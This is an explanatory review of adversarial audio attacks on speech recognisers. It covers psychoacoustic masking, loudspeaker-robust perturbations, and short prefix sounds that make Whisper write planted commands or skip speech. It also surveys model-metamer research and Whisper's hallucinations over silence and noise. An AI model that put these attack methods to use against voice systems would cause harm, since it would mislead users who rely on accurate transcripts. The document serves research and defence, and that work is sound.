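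Carlini and Wagner's figure compares the loudest moment of the perturbation with the loudest moment of the recording, so it is not an SNR. Speech is full of pauses and quiet consonants, and a steady hiss at 3% of the loudest vowel's amplitude may be hard to hear during that vowel but obvious in the pause after it. Carlini and Wagner did not run a listening test. They compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room, but people can often hear that noise when nobody is talking.

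Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, examined whether such measures match what people hear. Earlier work had conventionally treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable. On their demonstration page, Vadillo and Santana warn that people can easily detect perturbations even at low levels on this scale. They rate each clip by both the usual measure and one they propose. One clip is at −35 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by theirs, while another is at −30 dB and −13 dB, so the first clip has the quieter perturbation by the usual measure but the louder one by theirs.

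Vadillo and Santana asked 36 people to judge altered recordings, according to the Science of Security Virtual Organization's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*. They did not find a measure that works for every kind of sound. In an account from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says the problem remains unsolved and that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

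### Hiding one sound behind another

An attacker can make a perturbation harder to hear by putting it where louder sounds in the recording drown it out. In auditory masking, a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a weak tone at 1,100 Hz that people would easily hear on its own. MP3 software makes files smaller partly by discarding sounds that listeners would not hear. An attacker can add sound in the same places where the software would have removed it.

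In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) searched for small changes to recordings that would make a speech recogniser write a different sentence. The recogniser was Kaldi, an open-source system that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. They took hearing thresholds from MP3 compression, which give the loudest extra sound that people should not be able to hear at each moment and frequency. During the search, they scaled down any change that came close to the threshold.

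The attack was much harder when the perturbation had to stay below the thresholds of human perception. Schönherr and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each of 72 speech recordings and compared Kaldi's transcripts with the planted text. The word error rate was 2.14% without any thresholds, 11.07% when the perturbation could exceed them by up to 40 dB, and 138.21% when it could not exceed them at all. With more steps, the attack could still succeed under the strictest limit, but each step also added some noise. Many of the perturbations exceeded the thresholds, although Schönherr and colleagues describe their method as working below them.

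Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried masking on Lingvo, a recogniser from Google with a decoder. They began with a quiet perturbation that already worked, then reshaped it by minimising

ℓ(x + δ, t) + α · average of max(p_δ − θ_x, 0)

At each moment and frequency, p_δ is the level of the perturbation and θ_x is the masking threshold of the original recording. The penalty is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold. The perturbation can therefore be fairly loud under a loud vowel but has to be almost silent in a pause. The weight α rose while the attack was working and fell when it stopped.

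Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the planted sentences. It transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without error, even though its word error rate on them was just 4.47%.

Researchers who work on images usually limit how much any pixel can change. The panda's pixels moved by about one step on a scale of 256, or 0.4% of the range. In a 16-bit recording that uses its full range, a perturbation at −31 dB moves some samples by about 900 steps out of 32,768, or nearly 3%. Qin and colleagues point out that images changed within a uniform limit tend to look the same as the originals, but recordings changed this way don't sound the same. A masking threshold avoids this problem by allowing larger changes in some places than in others. Qin and colleagues suggest that researchers who work on images also try limits based on how people judge similarity.

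### Playing the recording aloud

Carlini and Wagner's recordings worked only as files fed directly to DeepSpeech. Playing one through a loudspeaker and recording it again removed the effect. The perturbation depended on exact values, which change when a room adds echoes and the loudspeaker and microphone alter the balance of frequencies. Random noise too faint to affect the transcript of a normal recording could also remove the planted sentence. Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations also failed every time in simulated rooms.

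Attackers can prepare for these distortions by searching for a perturbation that still works after many different simulated echoes, but this makes the perturbation louder. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma planted short phrases in clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They played the clips half a metre from a microphone, and DeepSpeech wrote the planted phrase ten times out of ten. These clips had SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was 21% to 98% of the music's. The songs in *CommanderSong* that worked through a loudspeaker had SNRs of 1.3 and 1.7 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was more than 80% of the song's.

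Qin and colleagues combined masking with simulated echoes. Lingvo wrote the whole planted sentence in about half of the tests in simulated rooms, but the attack did not succeed with real loudspeakers. They mention that an attack on an image also needs more distortion if it has to survive a printer and a camera, more than 16 times as much as one on a digital file.

### Hearing a noise and hearing the sentence

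Researchers' own listening tests cast doubt on their frequent description of these perturbations as unnoticeable, once the results for hearing something odd are separated from those for hearing the planted words. The table below includes *SirenAttack* (2019), whose participants listened to single spoken commands of the kind a recogniser might confuse with one another.

| Altered recordings | Listeners who noticed noise or something odd | Listeners who heard the planted words |
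|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method, tested by Qin and colleagues | 66% (19% for originals) | Not asked |
| Qin and colleagues, masked | 23% (19% for originals) | Not asked |
| Qin and colleagues, masked and made for simulated rooms | 83% (6% for originals) | Not asked |
| *CommanderSong*, files | 15% to 28%, depending on the type of music | None |
| *CommanderSong*, made for loudspeakers | 65.2% | None |
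| Yakura and Sakuma, made for loudspeakers | 32% to 56%, depending on the clip | None |
| *SirenAttack* | 49% | None |

Only the masked files come close to being unnoticeable, and listeners could still sometimes tell them from the originals. When Qin and colleagues played an original and its masked version one after the other, listeners picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They judged the two versions identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the same file played twice. These were demanding tests because listeners used headphones, could replay the clips and heard the original, which people rarely have for comparison.

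The evidence that people don't hear the planted sentence is much stronger. Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people listen through headphones in a soundproofed room and write down what they heard. None were native English speakers, but all were fluent enough for the task. They made errors in 12.59% of the words in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones. The only words they wrote that matched the planted sentence were short, common ones, such as "is" and "the", that were also in the original sentence.

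Schönherr and colleagues also played some perturbations without the speech that normally covers them. No listener recognised any speech in them, so the planted sentence was not a quiet voice behind a louder one. People were much better at noticing a loss of quality. In a separate test, 27 people usually rated the original above the altered versions, even those made using hearing thresholds. The main exception was a recording of birdsong, for which many people gave the original and altered versions similar ratings.

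Yakura and Sakuma's combined results for the six clips also give no sign that anyone heard the phrase. Listeners said they weren't sure in 104 of 150 answers. In the other 46, they picked one of the eight listed phrases and were right six times, or 13%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Those who noticed something odd compared it to birds in the background or a bad phone connection.

In the *CommanderSong* survey, 2.2% of participants thought that a noise came from the song itself, while 40% blamed the loudspeaker or something like a radio. Yakura and Sakuma mistakenly cite the 2.2% as the share who realised that the lyrics had changed. Fewer than 1% believed that there were words other than the lyrics, and none of the 204 participants could identify one, even after replaying the song. But on average only about a fifth had heard a given song before, and the rest would have struggled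 to tell whether the words differed from the lyrics. The failure to identify any planted word is therefore better evidence that people do not hear the planted words than the low number who suspected one.

Noise that people notice may reveal an attack, but if they don't hear the planted words in it, the machine has still made an error that they would not make. *Dompteur* (2021) describes an altered version of Kaldi meant to push perturbations into the range of human hearing. Attackers could still plant sentences, and a listening test confirmed that their perturbations had become audible.

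Software that examines a recording may find changes that no listener would hear. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, object that most research assumes a defender who can only listen.

### One sound for many recordings

Carlini and Wagner had to make a new perturbation for each recording, so their method would not work on speech that an attacker could not predict. They left open whether one perturbation could work on any recording. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) describes perturbations that work across recordings, at least for the easier task of making the transcript wrong. At one limit on loudness, the same added sound succeeded on 65% of recordings, far more than random noise with the same peak level. The recogniser's errors therefore depended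 much more on the shape of the added sound than on its size.

An attacker who adds a perturbation to a whole sentence still has to line the two up. Recent attacks on Whisper avoid this by playing a short sound before the speech begins. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) reviews several of them. Raina and colleagues found a 0.64-second sound that made Whisper stop without transcribing the speech that followed in more than 97% of cases. Raina and Gales made Whisper translate speech it was instructed to transcribe. Perturbations tailored to a single recording also work on Whisper. Olivier and Raj used them to make it transcribe sentences of their choosing at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 45 dB, where the perturbation's amplitude is between 0.6% and 2% of the speech's.

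Liu and colleagues extended the idea to 13 open recognisers, including six sizes and versions of Whisper and several of Meta's Omnilingual models. They made a separate sound of about a second for each model and purpose, and tested it on recordings they had not used to make it. In one set of tests, the sound had to make the model write "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe the speech as usual. This worked 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. On average, about 8% of the words after the planted phrase differed from the normal transcript, but around 20% did for two of the largest Whisper models.

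In another set, the sound had to make the model write a fixed command and ignore everything the speaker said. Whisper large-v3-turbo did so in 96% of cases and the older large-v3 in 84%. The results cover only the eight models with a decoder, and Liu and colleagues explain why a decoder matters. Each token it writes depends on those before it, so a sound at the start can influence everything that follows. If the decoder writes the command and then an end-of-text token, it stops before transcribing the speech. A CTC model cannot stop early in this way because it chooses a letter or a blank for every slice of the recording.

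The two tasks involve different kinds of error. A tone that a model transcribes as "Give me a wrong answer" is much like a short hidden command. In the other task, the tone makes Whisper leave the next sentence out of the transcript, even though the speech has not changed. A listener would hear a beep and then a person talking.

The attack also worked through a loudspeaker, with success rates of about 90% for both tasks across the models and rooms tested. Liu and colleagues shaped these sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. In the indoor tests the loudspeaker stood only 10 or 20 centimetres from the recording laptop, so the results don't show that the attack would work from across a room. The rates were lower in a moving car, between 73% and 83%. When five people spoke freely to a laptop running a small version of Whisper, the sounds still worked, although the search for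 them had not used these people's voices. Liu and colleagues needed the parameters of every model they attacked, and they did not test commercial services whose parameters are secret, which they left for future work.

On scales from 1 to 5, listeners rated the sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 for naturalness and between 2.8 and 3.4 for unusualness. Ordinary environmental sounds scored 4.1 and 1.7. These ratings don't measure whether people hear the planted words. Liu and colleagues argue that the sounds could still blend into everyday surroundings, which is plausible for a single beep in a busy office.

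Liu and colleagues describe a test in which a voice assistant using Whisper received the planted phrase "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and replied that it was Albuquerque. Zoom's transcript of the same conversation contained the question but not the phrase, which they take as confirmation that people would not notice it. Zoom's recogniser is also a machine, so the transcript shows only that the sound did not have the same effect on that recogniser. Earlier listening tests make it likely that people would miss the words too, but those tests used faint sounds mixed into speech or music, whereas this sound played on its own before the question.

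## Sounds and images that a network treats as equal and people cannot recognise

A network trained to recognise spoken words can give the same answer, with almost the same internal activity, to a spoken word and to a hiss in which nobody hears speech. This is the opposite of the error caused by the perturbations made for DeepSpeech and Whisper, which changed the machine's transcript while people still heard the same sentence.

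Human vision also treats some different inputs as equal, though to a milder degree. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor and both lights affect them in the same way. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to artificial networks. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same internal activity in a network as a given natural sound or image. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise words and for networks that recognise objects, then asked people to identify them. Because they used the same method for both, their results for hearing and vision are easier to compare than results from separate attacks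 on speech and pictures.

### How to make a metamer

A network processes its input in stages, and each stage calculates new numbers, its activations, from those of the stage before. Some information disappears on the way, much as phase disappears when a recogniser computes a spectrogram. For example, a unit that adds two inputs gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (−96, 100), so a later stage that receives only the 4 can't distinguish the two pairs. In a network that passes information in one direction, later stages can't recover a lost difference, so the range of inputs that the network treats as equal never shrinks from stage to stage.

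To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations that a natural sound or image produced at one stage. They then started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent, the method Carlini and Wagner used to plant sentences in speech. At each step they altered the noise slightly to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A stands for the activations of the natural input and A′ for those of the altered noise. The network itself stayed fixed. Each metamer took 24,000 steps.

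The adding unit shows why the result can look so strange. Suppose the natural input is (3, 1), which adds up to 4, and the noise is (−100, 96), which adds up to −4. Both inputs affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount until the sum is 4, which gives (−96, 100). The sum now matches, but the difference between the two inputs is still −196, as it was in the noise, because the unit doesn't respond to the difference. In a large network, too, features that a stage ignores tend to stay random. A metamer therefore lets people see or hear what a stage has kept.

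A metamer's activations never match the original's exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept only metamers that passed two checks. The match had to be far closer than chance, which they estimated by comparing a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

Josh McDermott, one of the researchers, told MIT News that if a good model of human speech recognition treats two sounds as the same, a human listener should too. The experiments used a less strict test. Participants only had to recognise the same word or object in the metamer, even if they could tell it apart from the original. A network trained to name words does not need to preserve the speaker's voice, so it would be unfair to fail it because a listener noticed a different voice.

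### What people recognised

The two hearing networks, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9, start with a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear. Their learned stages then identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Participants did the same task by typing part of a word and picking from the matching entries in a list of 793 words. In the image experiments, participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 300 milliseconds, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a clock or a truck.

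About 20 people took part in each experiment online. Each participant heard or saw each of the 400 sounds or images only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one stage, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original. Participants in the hearing experiments first had to pass a test for whether they were wearing headphones. In earlier laboratory experiments with the same tasks, people identified about 86% of natural words and 89% of natural images, and the online participants did about as well.

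People generally found metamers from early stages easy to recognise, and these closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell from stage to stage. It was close to chance by the final stage for all ten standard vision networks, and it dropped sharply for both hearing networks. The networks still labelled their own metamers as accurately as natural inputs. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise, and Jenelle Feather told MIT News that they have no features a person could use to identify an object or word.

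The image results strongly support her. Guessing among 16 categories gives 6.25%, so even a vague impression of an animal or a vehicle should have raised the score noticeably. For late stages, Feather and colleagues also found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers, such as regularly mistaking metamers of cats for dogs. This makes late-stage metamers better examples of alien errors than AlexNet's patterned images, which people could often match to their labels.

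The sound test leaves more room for partial recognition. A listener who could rule out half of the 793 words and guessed among the rest would be right about 0.25% of the time, which is hard to tell from pure guessing at 0.13%. The same listener would be right 75% of the time when choosing between the right word and one random wrong word. Lepori and Firestone found such a gap between the two kinds of test with hidden commands, and a two-answer test of the hearing metamers might show something similar.

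### Changes to training

One possible cause is that these networks learn from examples that people have labelled, whereas children learn to see and hear mostly without labels. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised vision networks, which learn without labels. These networks are trained to produce similar activations for two versions of the same picture, such as two different crops. The metamers of some of these networks were easier to recognise at intermediate stages, but recognition at the final stages was again near chance.

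Image networks rely more on texture than people do, which might also have explained why their metamers lack recognisable shapes. Researchers can reduce this bias by training networks on pictures repainted in other styles, so that an object's surface no longer reveals what it is. However, people found the metamers of two networks trained this way no easier to recognise.

In adversarial training, a program computes perturbations that would make the network err, and the network learns to give the correct label despite them. All five vision networks trained this way in the first set of tests had clearly more recognisable metamers than ordinary networks. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit didn't come just from practice with noisy pictures. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural images, and the scores slightly overstate how recognisable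 the metamers were, because people choosing among 16 options can do better than chance even with severely distorted pictures.

Feather and colleagues added the perturbations for the hearing networks either to the waveform or to the cochleagram calculated from it. Perturbing the waveform made the metamers more recognisable in four of five comparisons with ordinary networks. Perturbing the cochleagram helped more for both types of network. Many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable in either case.

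### Metamers shown to other networks

Networks do not seem to all share one way of hearing or seeing that people lack. Feather and colleagues tested whether each network could recognise the metamers of every other network for the same sense. Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used vision network. Across hundreds of stages in both senses, people tended to be better at recognising the metamers that other networks also recognised.

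A large part of what each network ignores is specific to that network, and Feather and colleagues call these "idiosyncratic invariances". Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, which suggests that it removes some of these invariances. Other networks also recognised the metamers of an ordinary hearing network more easily than those of the comparable vision network. Feather and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the hearing networks start with the same cochleagram.

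This finding limits what metamers can reveal about machine perception in general. If CochResNet50 labels a hiss with a particular word, another recogniser with the same accuracy may well label it differently. The hearing and vision networks both tend to develop such blind spots, but the blind spots differ even between networks trained on the same pictures.

### Robust networks with unrecognisable metamers

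Adversarial training makes networks more robust to perturbations and makes their metamers more recognisable to people. The correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73 across 26 vision networks and 0.63 across 17 hearing networks, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the networks in the same order. Most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks, which did better on both measures, and the rest. Such a gap produces a high correlation even if robustness and recognisability are unrelated within each group.

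Feather and colleagues then compared 25 vision networks that had all received adversarial training and found a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

A comparison of two altered versions of AlexNet is more persuasive. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, so that fine detail is less likely to turn into false coarse patterns, like the ripples in a photograph of a striped shirt. VOneAlexNet starts with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain and is trained with noise added to their output. Both resisted adversarial perturbations equally well, and better than ordinary AlexNet, but LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much more recognisable than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at the intermediate stages.

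The two properties can come apart because they concern different sets of inputs. If f is the network's answer and h is what people report, the requirements are:

- Robustness: if people can't tell x′ from x, then f(x′) = f(x).
- Recognisable metamers: if x′ and x produce the same activity at a stage, then h(x′) = h(x).

The adding unit shows that a network can be robust to small changes and still fail the metamer test. If a classifier outputs "yes" whenever the sum is between 3 and 5, changing each input of (3, 1) by up to 0.1 cannot alter its answer, because the sum changes by at most 0.2. But the classifier also outputs "yes" for (−96, 100). Conversely, a stage that copies both inputs passes the metamer test, because its only metamer is the original. The next stage may still have a decision boundary so close to (3, 1) that a tiny change alters the answer. Feather and colleagues point out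 that a network that merely copied its input would pass their test but explain nothing about perception.

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse in one respect. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist perturbations up to a fixed size are more likely than ordinary networks to keep their answer when a change of that size turns the input into something else. This training teaches a network to give the same answer to everything within a certain distance of the original, which may include, for example, a 3 that a few extra strokes have turned into an 8. The finding is compatible with the metamer results because a metamer made from noise can be much further from the original. The training may therefore remove some errors on distant inputs while adding errors on nearby ones.

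How well a network predicted brain activity did not reliably indicate whether people could recognise its metamers either. The first five vision networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of such predictions. Across all the hearing networks, the correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how accurately it predicted activity in the auditory cortex was −0.06. The correlation was 0.58 for the part of the cortex that responds to speech, but this was not significant after Feather and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

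### Images that look like one thing and score as another

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already found a striking form of this error in image networks. They built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing anything, uses the first 1,000 as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and ignores the rest when it chooses a label. If z₁ is the list of scores from one image and n₂ is the list of ignored numbers from another, running the network backwards gives a new image:

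x′ = F⁻¹(z₁, n₂)

One can do the same with pairs of numbers by recording each pair's sum and difference. Combining the sum of (3, 1), which is 4, with the difference of (60, 40), which is 20, gives (12, −8).

The new images look like the second picture, but the network gives them exactly the same scores for all 1,000 categories as it gives the first. The network classifies ordinary images reasonably well; its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of test images, compared with 24.7% for ResNet50. Jacobsen and colleagues also used gradient descent to produce the effect in ResNet152, which can't be run backwards, but the scores matched only approximately.

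The researchers did not test human participants, and relied on readers to see that the pictures had changed. They also aimed for this result by choosing a second picture of something else. Metamers made from noise are a fairer sample of what a network ignores because the search does not steer them away from the original category.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the error to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once a network has found one cue that predicts the label, this loss does little to make it use others. The numbers that the network ignored contained much of the useful information. A second classifier that received only those numbers identified digits better than the network's own scores did.

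The study tested the explanation on images of handwritten digits with an extra cue. In one set, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. The study then measured how often the networks were wrong when the pixel was removed or the textures were shuffled. A new training method penalised the network when a second classifier could read the digit from the numbers the network ignored.

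| Network and training | Errors without the pixel | Errors with shuffled textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual cost | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, usual cost | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, added penalty | 34.7% | 60.0% |

With the extra cue, all of these networks made almost no errors. A person would hardly notice the missing pixel, but the networks relied on it and neglected the shape of the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the change of network. For the same network, the penalty reduced errors by about 22 points without the pixel and 14 with shuffled textures. This supports their explanation, but many errors remained.

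A training objective based on labels can't be the whole cause, because the late-stage metamers of self-supervised networks were just as unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent a word and the speaker's voice separately and use whichever it needs, rather than discard the voice to recognise the word. Similarly, a system that stored both the sum and the difference of two inputs could report the sum without confusing (3, 1) with (−96, 100). Storing everything is not enough by itself, though, because the reversible network did so and still used little of the information it kept when choosing a label.

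### Inputs that never occur naturally

One objection is that nobody will meet a metamer outside a laboratory. Training determines how a network responds to natural sounds and images, and a long search among all other possible inputs is bound to find some odd responses. Feather and colleagues partly agree. They write that training selects one of many functions that fit the data, so it is unsurprising that networks that respond alike to natural inputs differ on others. They also note that similar networks often resemble people when they recognise speech or judge the pitch and location of natural sounds. Metamers are therefore a poor guide to how often a recogniser will err in ordinary use.

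The evidence is against the claim that the search itself produces noise regardless of the network. The activations usually matched very closely, and small variations in the match did not predict which metamers people could recognise. The same search, also starting from noise, produced recognisable metamers for early stages and for some later stages of adversarially trained networks.

Feather and colleagues also tried adding a preference for smooth images to the search. This made the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more, and the metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images. The researchers normally avoid such preferences because they hide what the network ignores. For the adding unit, a preference for two inputs of similar value would turn (−96, 100) into (2, 2), which is much closer to (3, 1). The improvement would come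 entirely from the preference, since the unit would still output 4 for all three pairs.

Gradient descent may find some kinds of metamer more often than others. This could distort comparisons between networks if the search found one network's unrecognisable metamers more often than another's. The basic result would still hold, because even one unrecognisable metamer is an input that the network treats as equal to a word or object and people do not.

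Each person might also have blind spots that other people don't share. If researchers could search a listener's brain as they search a network, they might find a hiss that only this person hears as a word. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because the search needs access to every parameter. Their main reply is that adversarial training and smoothing greatly reduced the blind spots of networks, so a recognition system need not have so many. But this result for networks isn't evidence that people have few.

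### Searching with people's answers

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, August 2026) offers a partial way round this obstacle. The researchers start from a photograph instead of noise and use people's answers to find out how far they can change it before anyone notices. They use a network, a ResNet50 with adversarial training, only to choose the directions of change. They take three directions from each of an early, a middle and a late stage of the network, based on which features tend to occur together in a picture.

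Eight participants saw the original and the altered picture in random order, then one of the two again, and said which it was. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, to one side of where they were looking. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one error. A decrease and an increase are equally likely when p² = ½, where p is the chance of a correct answer, so the procedure settles on changes for which people answer correctly about 70.7% of the time.

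Kamao and colleagues found that changes based on the network's early stage had to be larger for people to notice them than changes based on its middle and late stages, by all four measures of image difference they used. They conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing, which at first seems the reverse of what the metamers showed.

The two studies measured different things, however. Early stages keep nearly everything, so their metamers resemble the originals and people recognise them easily. But these stages also respond to details that people overlook, which is what the 2026 study measured. An early stage can therefore have too little invariance by human standards while a late stage has too much. These results also do not show that late stages are free of blind spots, because a search that starts from a photograph and stops when people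 notice a change never reaches images that look like noise. Kamao and colleagues tested only one network and a few directions of change, derived from just 1,000 images. They warn that directions calculated separately for each image might suit early vision better.

They did not test sounds, and research on hearing has advanced less. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule. *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reproduces Signatures of Human Speech Perception* (Elbanna, 2025) presents PARROT, a network with a simulated inner ear that turns continuous speech into linguistic units. It compares PARROT with human listeners but does not use metamers. No one seems to have published a metamer test of Whisper or other recognisers that write whole sentences. The method should work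 on the part of Whisper that processes sound, because a computer can calculate gradients through that part, which is all the method needs. The hearing networks in the 2023 study named one word per clip and had no decoder, so their errors came entirely from how they processed the sound.

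## Sentences that Whisper writes when nobody speaks

An attacker can use a specially designed sound to make Whisper write words that nobody said. Whisper also makes up words without an attack, when the audio contains only a pause, a humming machine or a barking dog. These hallucinations affect many people because Whisper is widely used. When Fortune (2024) reported on the problem, users had downloaded one version 4.2 million times in a month, and engineers said they had never seen another transcription tool hallucinate as much.

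### Invented sentences in interviews

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings, each about one sentence long, through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews in which 437 people retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group.

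The researchers found hallucinations by comparing the two runs. For a recording of someone saying "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the second. A program picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than what the speaker had said, and the researchers checked these by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings (1.4%). Across both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%) contained one. Koenecke and colleagues say this is probably an undercount, because their method misses any sentence that Whisper added identically in both runs. The method may therefore have missed stock phrases in particular.

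Researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. After a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, for example, Whisper added a line about a blood-soaked stroller. Other transcripts contained invented relatives, illnesses or web addresses. Their definition of harm was broad and included thanking an audience for watching, which would be more likely to confuse readers than to hurt anyone.

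Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, which made up 41% of the average recording with aphasia and 15% of the others. But within each group, the recordings with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without). In a statistical model that also included age, education and other factors, raising the share of silence from 15% to 41% increased the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten more spoken words increased them by about 75%. Pauses therefore seem to contribute, but they explain only part of the problem in these interviews.

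When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings. In the spring, it had hallucinated in 83% of the runs on those 187 recordings, so the drop is too large to be chance. They attribute it to an update to Whisper.

### Stock phrases over noise

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) used sounds without speech, so that any text Whisper wrote would be an invention rather than a mishearing. They took collections of everyday sounds, removed files whose labels suggested voices or music, and added artificial noise and silence. Whisper large-v3 wrote letters or numbers for 40.3% of the final 301,317 files.

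Whisper often wrote the same things. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. About two thirds of the hallucinations were texts that occurred more than once, including "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and a credit for the volunteers who subtitle videos on Amara.org. Barański and colleagues trace many of the common phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

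Whisper's text had little to do with the sound. The researchers cut or repeated each of 200 files to make clips of different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the 30-second clips. Less than a third of this text matched what it had written for the original file. Some of Whisper's text did fit the sound, such as "meow" and "woof" for animal sounds. Barański and colleagues count these as hallucinations because nobody spoke, but they are not alien errors, since a listener can easily see why a recogniser might write "meow" for a cat.

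Noise around real speech had a similar effect. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. One second of added sound led to detectable hallucinations in 0.3% of cases, and 30 seconds in 44.5%. Pure silence was nearly as harmful as noise, averaging 17.1% across all lengths compared with 21.1% for noise.

### How language habits fill the gap

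Whisper's encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the text one token at a time. The probability of a text y with n tokens given the sound x, P(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on x and on the tokens before it. The transcript stays empty if the decoder chooses the end-of-text token first. If the sound says nothing about the words, x makes no difference and drops out of the product:

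P(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

When nobody speaks, Whisper acts only as a language model and writes whatever its training made likely, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

The explanation is incomplete, because noise is evidence of whether anyone spoke. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y), where P(x | y) is the chance of this sound if the transcript is y, and P(y) is the chance of that transcript before the sound is considered. The hum of a fridge is far more likely when nobody is speaking than when someone says "thanks for watching", so a system that weighed the evidence properly would write nothing. Whisper must therefore first fail to recognise that nobody is speaking, and only then can its language habits determine the words.

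Whisper's training can explain both failures. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, without checking the accompanying text by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that some stretches of silence, noise or music may have come with arbitrary text. If "thanks for watching" often appears in subtitles during closing music, Whisper could learn to write it for similar music even when nobody speaks.

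Once the decoder has written one word, the next ones can follow easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "thanks" has a probability of 0.4 as the first token and "end of text" has 0.3. A decoder that always takes the likeliest token writes "thanks". It may then give "for" a probability of 0.9, and "watching" 0.9 after that. Whisper has a filter that is supposed to catch such text, but it discards a transcript only if the decoder gives a high probability to a special no-speech token and the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' probabilities is below −1. Here the average is

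(ln 0.4 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.9) / 3 ≈ −0.38

and the filter keeps the phrase. The two easy words hide the decoder's doubt about the first. Aparin and colleagues report that real hallucinations often pass the filter with high confidence.

Repetition loops probably arise in a similar way. Barański and colleagues give the example "New York City City of New York City of New York". A phrase that has just occurred twice is likely to occur again, and without speech, nothing in the audio makes the decoder move on. A decoder that always picks the most likely token can then repeat the phrase until it reaches a length limit. About 9% of the hallucinations over non-speech sounds contained loops.

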